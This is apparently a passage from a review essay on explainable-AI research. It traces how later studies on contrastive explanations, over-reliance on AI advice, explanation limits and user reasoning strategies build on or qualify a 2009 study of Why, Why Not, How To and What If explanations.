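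Other researchers mostly used the questions rather than the ranking. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built a bank of questions that users might ask about an AI product, and used it to interview 20 design practitioners at IBM. They described Lim and Dey's question types as the closest to their purpose, and judged that How, Why, Why Not and What If applied directly to machine learning. They discuss Lim and Dey's study of which explanations people want and their toolkit, but not the experiments with Avrahami.

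Liao and colleagues also separated two questions about change. "How to be that" is about what would have to change to get a different output, much like a How To explanation. "How to still be this" is about what could change without affecting the output. The 2009 study had no equivalent of the second question, which would have helped correct the mistaken idea that the person in the exercise example only had to move faster. Part of the answer would be that, with Body Temperature at 4 and Heart Rate at 1, the output stays Not Exercising at any Pace.

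Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) later built a design method on the question bank. Their paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, proposed that designers use users' questions to choose the explanation technique and then to evaluate the result. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), whose review *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* draws on 222 papers, credit Lim and Dey with first establishing such questions as a way to express what users want to know. They add that researchers often write the questions themselves instead of collecting them from users.

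### Are Why questions really Why Not questions?

Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research on explanation is best known for concluding that people's why questions are usually contrastive. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues explain in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) that someone who asks "Why P?" often means "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what they expected. A good answer can skip every reason that applies equally to P and Q. The foil also shows what the person believed, and so where their understanding is incomplete.

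Miller argued that most users who ask for an explanation want to know why something else did not happen, and the 2019 workshop paper agreed. If that is right, Why Not explanations should be central, but the 2009 study ranked them second.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. The abstract labels in Experiment 2 gave participants little reason to expect any particular output, so they were not asking why the system had not produced a different one, which is what a Why Not explanation covers.

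The system in the 2009 study had only two possible outputs, so the Why explanation already contained the contrast. Buçinca and colleagues likewise expect contrastive explanations to be most valuable when there are many possible answers and the alternative to compare against is less obvious. The 2009 result is evidence about two ways of wording an explanation, but not much about whether people want contrasts when something surprises them.

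Buçinca and colleagues tested contrastive explanations in a setting where people did have expectations. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants made five choices alone, then 14 with whatever help their condition provided, then five more alone. The AI was a simulation that gave the best answer in 10 of the 14 cases.

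One group got ordinary explanations, which gave all the reasons for the AI's choice. For Natalie, the AI suggested pilates and explained why its intensity, benefits and setting all suited her. A second group read that many people would choose resistance training, and then read only about flexibility, where pilates is better. This alternative, or foil, came from a model trained on the choices of people who had worked without help. A third group got the same kind of contrast, but with a random foil. A fourth group chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's choice was better.

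| Condition | Correct in the final test | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with own choice | 43% | 59% |

The final scores are adjusted for how well people did at the start. Scores were eight percentage points higher with the predicted contrast than with the ordinary explanation. The difference was statistically significant, but on a five-question test it amounts to less than half a question per person. Scores with the random contrast were about the same as with the ordinary explanation. This suggests that a contrast helps when it addresses something the person might have thought, which the 2009 Why Not explanations were unlikely to do.

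The evidence for this is mixed. The difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p=.09). People whose own choice was used as the foil did not score significantly higher than people given ordinary explanations, even though a person's own choice ought to be the perfect foil. This may be because those whose choice matched the AI's got an ordinary explanation, so they saw fewer contrasts.

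The experiment also measured how well participants learned to choose exercises, whereas the 2009 study measured how well participants learned how a system worked. The results support Miller's view that contrasts are useful, but they do not show that the 2009 ranking was wrong for the task used in that study.

### Does more trust lead to better decisions?

The right-hand column of the table shows a more serious problem, which is that people followed wrong advice more than half the time, whichever explanation they got. When the AI was wrong, participants who had its help chose correctly in only 14% of cases, compared with 29% for those working alone. The contrasts could not help much in these cases, because the alternative shown beside the AI's wrong suggestion was always even worse.

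By 2021, researchers knew that explanations could leave people over-reliant on AI. That year, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that pushed people to think for themselves, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's advice. They found that these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and explanation immediately, but that people liked them less.

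More recent studies often find that explanations make people rely on an AI more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when they saw them with a neutral explanation than without one. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people chose whether to let an AI estimate a house price or use their own estimate. Counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values made them choose the AI more often, but single-value counterfactuals and feature-importance scores made no significant difference. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

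A single score may not show whether people rely on an AI in the right cases. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and someone follows 80% of its advice but can't tell good advice from bad. They respond correctly 68 times, by following 64 pieces of good advice and rejecting four pieces of bad advice. If an explanation persuades them to follow 90% of both the good and the bad advice, they respond correctly 74 times, even though they reject only two of the 20 pieces of bad advice.

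In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down by type of data. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the explanations may not have made wrong advice more persuasive, but there is no sign that they helped people spot it.

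Some explanations do seem to help. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied answers that a language model generates from retrieved documents. Participants saw a good answer beside a weaker one and said which they trusted more, first without explanations and then with them. They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 of 300 with them.

That is a large change, but the explanations made the task much easier. All were truthful by design, and some included a statement that the weaker answer had no traceable source. Still, participants did not favour the better answer in 45% of comparisons, sometimes because the weaker one was clearer or more practical. Some participants said that sources didn't matter for a subjective question. Only 21 people took part, and the six who completed every task supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Łajewska and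 Balog report no significance tests, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result. Citations linking a chatbot's claims to the analysis behind them raised people's accuracy ratings for correct claims and appeared to lower them for incorrect ones. People may not act on these ratings, though.

In both of these successes, the explanation gave people something to check the output against. A reasoning trace like those in the 2009 study usually doesn't. If a phone mistakes music for conversation, its Why explanation can accurately describe how it reached the wrong answer. The user will notice the mistake only if they have information the phone lacks, such as that nobody is talking.

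*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. This is a correlation, and people who were already suspicious may have been the ones who looked at the evidence. Reported reliance also predicted how often people followed the AI's advice, but it accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Trust ratings like those from 2009 are therefore somewhat informative about behaviour, but a poor substitute for observing it.

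### What people read into an explanation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) cite the 2009 study and six other works to support the general point that explanation needs vary with the user, task and context. The citation is loose, because Lim, Dey and Avrahami did not ask participants in their experiments what they needed. The findings of *Explanation Navigator* are more closely related to the 2009 study than the citation suggests.

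Xuan and colleagues first interviewed nine people about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change as one fact about them changed. Each curve is in effect a series of What If answers. All nine participants also used the curves to judge which facts had mattered most to the current score, which the curves cannot show. Participants were also given two other kinds of explanation. Together with the curves, these answered every question, but they did not reliably correct such mistakes. Some people thought the new charts confirmed what they already believed.

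When a system offers Why, Why Not, How To and What If explanations side by side, users may not notice where one type stops being informative, even though each answers a different question.

The Navigator is a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and provides an explanation that can. Xuan and colleagues tested it with 316 people, using either the curves or a chart of how much each fact contributed to the score. Participants could use the chatbot while studying two sample applicants, but not during the test that followed. Some test questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

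| Share of unanswerable questions recognised | Contribution chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also gives a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the full Navigator chatbot also did better on the questions that had answers, which suggests they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. They spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without a chatbot, which may account for some of the gain. The two chatbot groups spent similar amounts of time, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

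The 2009 tests had no equivalent check on whether people knew what an explanation left out.

### Lim's recent work

Lim argues that researchers should model how people reason with explanations instead of looking for a single explanation that always works best. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compare decision trees with weights, which show how much each input counts towards the output. Earlier studies had disagreed about which is easier to understand.

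The researchers began by asking 24 people to think aloud, and identified seven strategies. With weights, for example, some people did rough arithmetic, while others looked for the most influential inputs. The researchers then built a computer model that simulates how a user forgets what they have learned and chooses among these strategies by weighing the chance of a correct answer against the time it takes. The 2009 results showed a similar trade-off between accuracy and speed.

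A study with 340 people and 27,600 trials provided data to test the model. Participants predicted an AI's output or changed one input to get a different output. Weights helped most with judging wine quality, where the inputs had a fairly simple, additive effect. Rules helped most with classifying mushrooms, where the relationships were more complicated. People found it harder to change an output than to predict one, whichever explanation they had. The simulated user reproduced most of these results and matched people's answers better than standard machine-learning models did.

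Rawshan and colleagues also found that people predicted less accurately when they had to remember the rules than when they could read them. The 2009 scores depended on memory too, so they probably understate how well someone could use a Why explanation that stayed on screen.

Unlike in 2009, the AI here was a neural network, and the trees and weights were simpler models that approximated it. Someone could learn such an explanation perfectly and still predict the wrong output, which could not happen when the explanation came from the same tree that produced the output.
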